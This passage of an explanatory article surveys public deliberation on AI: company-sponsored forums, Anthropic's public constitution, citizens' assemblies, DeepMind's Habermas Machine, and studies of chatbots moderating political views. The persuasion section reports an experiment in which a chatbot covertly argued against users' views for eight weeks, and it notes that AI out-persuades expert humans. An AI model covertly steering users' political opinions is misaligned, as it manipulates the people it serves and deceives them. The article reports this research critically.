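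Neither the lab nor Meta gives before-and-after percentages or states who paid in its public summary. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings but names no product that the company changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of what the company was already focusing on. This is a convenient result for a sponsor, and the forum would be more impressive if it had led a company to drop something it wanted to do.

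The forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. Participants could ask for an approval button, but the guiding questions did not include whether companies should build more capable agents.

A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had asked members of the public about proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which regulates software that makes decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado sample is small for guiding a legislature, since a result near 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 points. The legislators who narrowed the act in 2026 had no obligation to consider the poll.

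### Writing rules for a model

Some exercises have produced text that developers can train a model on. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* cites the project as an early example of public input. Participants proposed principles on a website and voted on each other's, but did not discuss them face to face or hear from experts, so the project was closer to a structured survey than a deliberative poll.

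About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each list. The models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added a principle on disability to the constitution for Claude 3. This is one of the few clear cases of a company changing a product after an exercise like this.

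Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested a longer process with funding from OpenAI. Members of the public answered open questions and rated each other's answers. GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into draft rules for chatbots. Experts and the public revised these rules before a final vote. On topics such as medical advice, at least 70 per cent of people in each party supported the final rules.

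The process relies on "bridging-based ranking", which favours statements that appeal to opposing groups. Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans agree with one statement about AI, while 62 per cent of each party agree with another. In an evenly divided country, the first has more support overall, at 65 per cent. But a simple bridging rule scores each statement by its lowest support in any group, so the second ranks higher, with 62 against 40. The rule is good at finding common ground, but it can give a low rank to a correct warning that only one party believes.

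The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI in many countries. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, it announced a round on AI agents to accompany the Stanford forum. The organisation acknowledges the limits of this kind of work in its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, where it writes that oversight of AI exists in principle but "usable leverage remains limited".

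### Assemblies for governments

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked residents in 2026 how its government should use AI. The local radio station KNKX had reported that some governments in Washington state were using AI without clear policies. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (Sanford, 2026) puts the number of residents at 29. The residents considered bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as ways AI could make county services more efficient.

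*Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council formally recognised the assembly's work in July. Recognition takes little effort, so a better test of the assembly's effect is how many of its 35 recommendations become county policy. The council can adopt them because they concern its own staff and services.

The Swiss assembly produced 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control. The university itself organised the assembly, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* offers the report as a "compass" for policymakers, who are free to ignore it. An assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia had a more direct route to lawmakers. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* explains that the assembly's recommendations on AI in public services go to the state parliament for a debate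 and then to the relevant committee. The parliament has to discuss the recommendations in public but can reject them all.

Starting in May 2026, California's state government invited every resident to comment on AI through an online programme called Engaged California, rather than selecting participants at random. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports strong support for holding companies accountable for harm, limiting the burden of AI on people and the environment, and setting rules for safe use. One participant wanted to compel companies to "open up their black box". The governor's office expects the recommendations to guide policy. But people who volunteer for a consultation on AI probably care more about it than most Californians do, so a random sample would be a safer guide to what residents as a whole want.

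Elsewhere, governments have been slow to take up the idea. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, summarised in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. It had to repeat the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* argues for a permanent assembly in Britain.

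### A machine that drafts agreement

Deliberation is expensive partly because each small group needs a skilled moderator. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of an AI system that does part of a mediator's job, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together as equals. It works like this:

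1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Members read the winning draft and write criticisms, and the machine repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

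The voting rule matters because it can select a compromise that few people would name as their favourite. Suppose two members of a group of five rank draft A first, B second and C third. Two others rank C first, B second and A third, and the fifth likes B best. If everyone voted only for their favourite, A and C would tie and B would come last. But three members prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so a rule that compares the drafts in pairs picks B.

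More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges also rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

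A score of 56 per cent is modestly above the 50 that would mean no preference, and the human mediators were participants with no professional training. The machine doesn't check facts, so if all five members believe the same false claim about AI, it will help them express that claim more clearly. Because members never talk to each other, the method also lacks the personal contact that Fishkin and colleagues think made people warmer towards the other party.

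Governments mostly use AI for more routine tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes 50 cases from 22 countries, in which the most common uses were sorting large numbers of comments, answering questions and translating.

People may also be less willing to join a deliberation if they learn that AI will run it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found this in an earlier study, which they cite in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026). In their new experiment, with 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain, people judged political outreach by a chatbot less acceptable than the same outreach by a person. These were reactions to a description, and people might become more relaxed about AI in these roles once they had tried it.

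### Arguing with a chatbot

A chatbot can also take the place of a political opponent. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments in which 1,035 Americans talked with a chatbot. It argued against each person's view on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation or energy, whichever topic they held the most extreme view on. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own and asked questions. A control group instead had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

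Both versions made participants' positions less extreme than the control group's, by about 0.27 standard deviations. That would make the average person who argued with the chatbot more moderate than roughly 61% of the control group. Only the receptive version with questions made participants feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them, by 0.23 to 0.31 standard deviations compared with the control group. The blunt version seems to have made those feelings worse, so a chatbot can moderate someone's opinion on guns while making them dislike people on the other side a little more.

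Hruschka and Appel took their measurements straight after the chat, so the effects may have faded within days. A longer study from May 2026 had less encouraging results. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans either argued with a chatbot or wrote an essay alone. Some defended their own view and others had to defend the opposite one. Most did a second session two weeks later.

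Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues found that people who defended their own side in an argument with a chatbot became less polarised than those who played devil's advocate, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They had expected playing devil's advocate to work best, in line with the common teaching practice of making students argue against their own beliefs to open their minds. Defending one's own side probably worked better because the chatbot then presents the opposing case, whereas a devil's advocate hears their own views repeated back. Two weeks later, the devil's advocates were slightly better able to see other viewpoints, but that result came from an unplanned analysis.

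With all conditions combined, talking to the chatbot did not reduce dislike of opponents significantly more than writing an essay did. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Arguing one's own side with the chatbot slightly weakened support for democratic norms compared with writing an essay, much as some of the treatments without AI did.

### The same skill, used for persuasion

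The chatbots in these experiments moved people towards the middle because researchers told them to, but the same ability can move people in any direction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is stronger evidence of persuasion than a changed survey answer.

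*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) addresses the fear that a company could slip political arguments into everyday chatbot conversations without telling anyone. In an experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The users' opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

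The covert chatbot's small effect is reassuring about this kind of manipulation. It could address its subject only when the subject came up, whereas the open chatbot could spend a whole conversation on it. But a 1-point shift across many millions of users could still decide a close vote, and other subjects might come up more often than an economic policy.

The 21-point figure is the more worrying one for deliberation. An assembly member who asks a chatbot to explain the arguments about AI safety is having the kind of focused conversation in which AI is most persuasive, and an AI company may have built the chatbot. Openness gives some protection, since warnings of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. An assembly could publish the chatbot's instructions and let members question human experts as well. It could also give different groups different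 models and compare the groups' conclusions.

### Small groups, sponsors and ignored advice

Critics point out that a few hundred people can change their minds without anyone else noticing. Scaling up is hard because ten million Americans deliberating at once in groups of 13 would need about 770,000 moderators. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator could do the job online and achieve some of the effects of a face-to-face poll. That would make it more realistic to hold a "Deliberation Day", an old proposal for the whole country to meet in small groups before an election.

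A less demanding option is to have a small group advise everyone else. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen randomly selected citizens have studied ballot measures and written a page of findings for the official voters' guide. This gives voters a cue that doesn't come from a party. The local votes on data centres would be a good place to try this, because residents have to decide anyway and many don't have time to read about power grids.

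The choice of sponsor is a harder problem. The Living Library's *Big Tech driven deliberative projects* introduces a paper by Malkin and Alnemr on who commissions the technology companies' forums, what questions they cover and what comes of them. Even an honest sponsor can shape the result by choosing the questions. A biased briefing can also mislead every participant in the same way, however many there are. Advisory committees with opposing views are a good defence against a slanted briefing, but not against the omission of a question from the agenda.

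Some advocates therefore want an assembly that neither companies nor governments control. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a global assembly to help set the pace of AI development. It compares the AI race to a hunt in which everyone eats well if all the hunters wait for a stag, but any of them can ruin it by chasing a hare. Suppose there are five AI companies. Slowing down is worth 3 to each if all five do it and nothing otherwise, while racing is always worth 1. If each company is 80 per cent likely to keep a promise to slow down, the other four all do so about 41 per cent of the time, and slowing down is worth 1.2 on average. At 70 per cent it is worth only 0.7, so each company does better by racing.

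On this view, a modest increase in trust could be enough to slow the race, but Landemore and Tang doubt that inspectors hired by the companies can provide it. An independent assembly might be more credible. Someone would still have to pay for it and write its briefing, though, and a company or government that values winning the race more than a shared slowdown would have no reason to listen.

Even a good recommendation may never be adopted. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate convention "unfiltered", and then dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland had more success with an assembly of 99 citizens, which recommended legalising abortion in 2017. The government put the constitutional ban to a referendum, and two-thirds of voters chose to remove it. In 2024, however, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments that had grown out of a later assembly,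 although the government had changed the wording.

Those votes are also a reason not to make recommendations binding. Nobody elected the members of an assembly, and voters can't remove them if they are wrong about AI. A reasonable middle course is to require the government to accept each recommendation or explain in public why it won't. This works best when the assembly's sponsor has power over the subject, as Snohomish County does over its own use of AI, but no county, and perhaps no single country, can control the pace of frontier AI.
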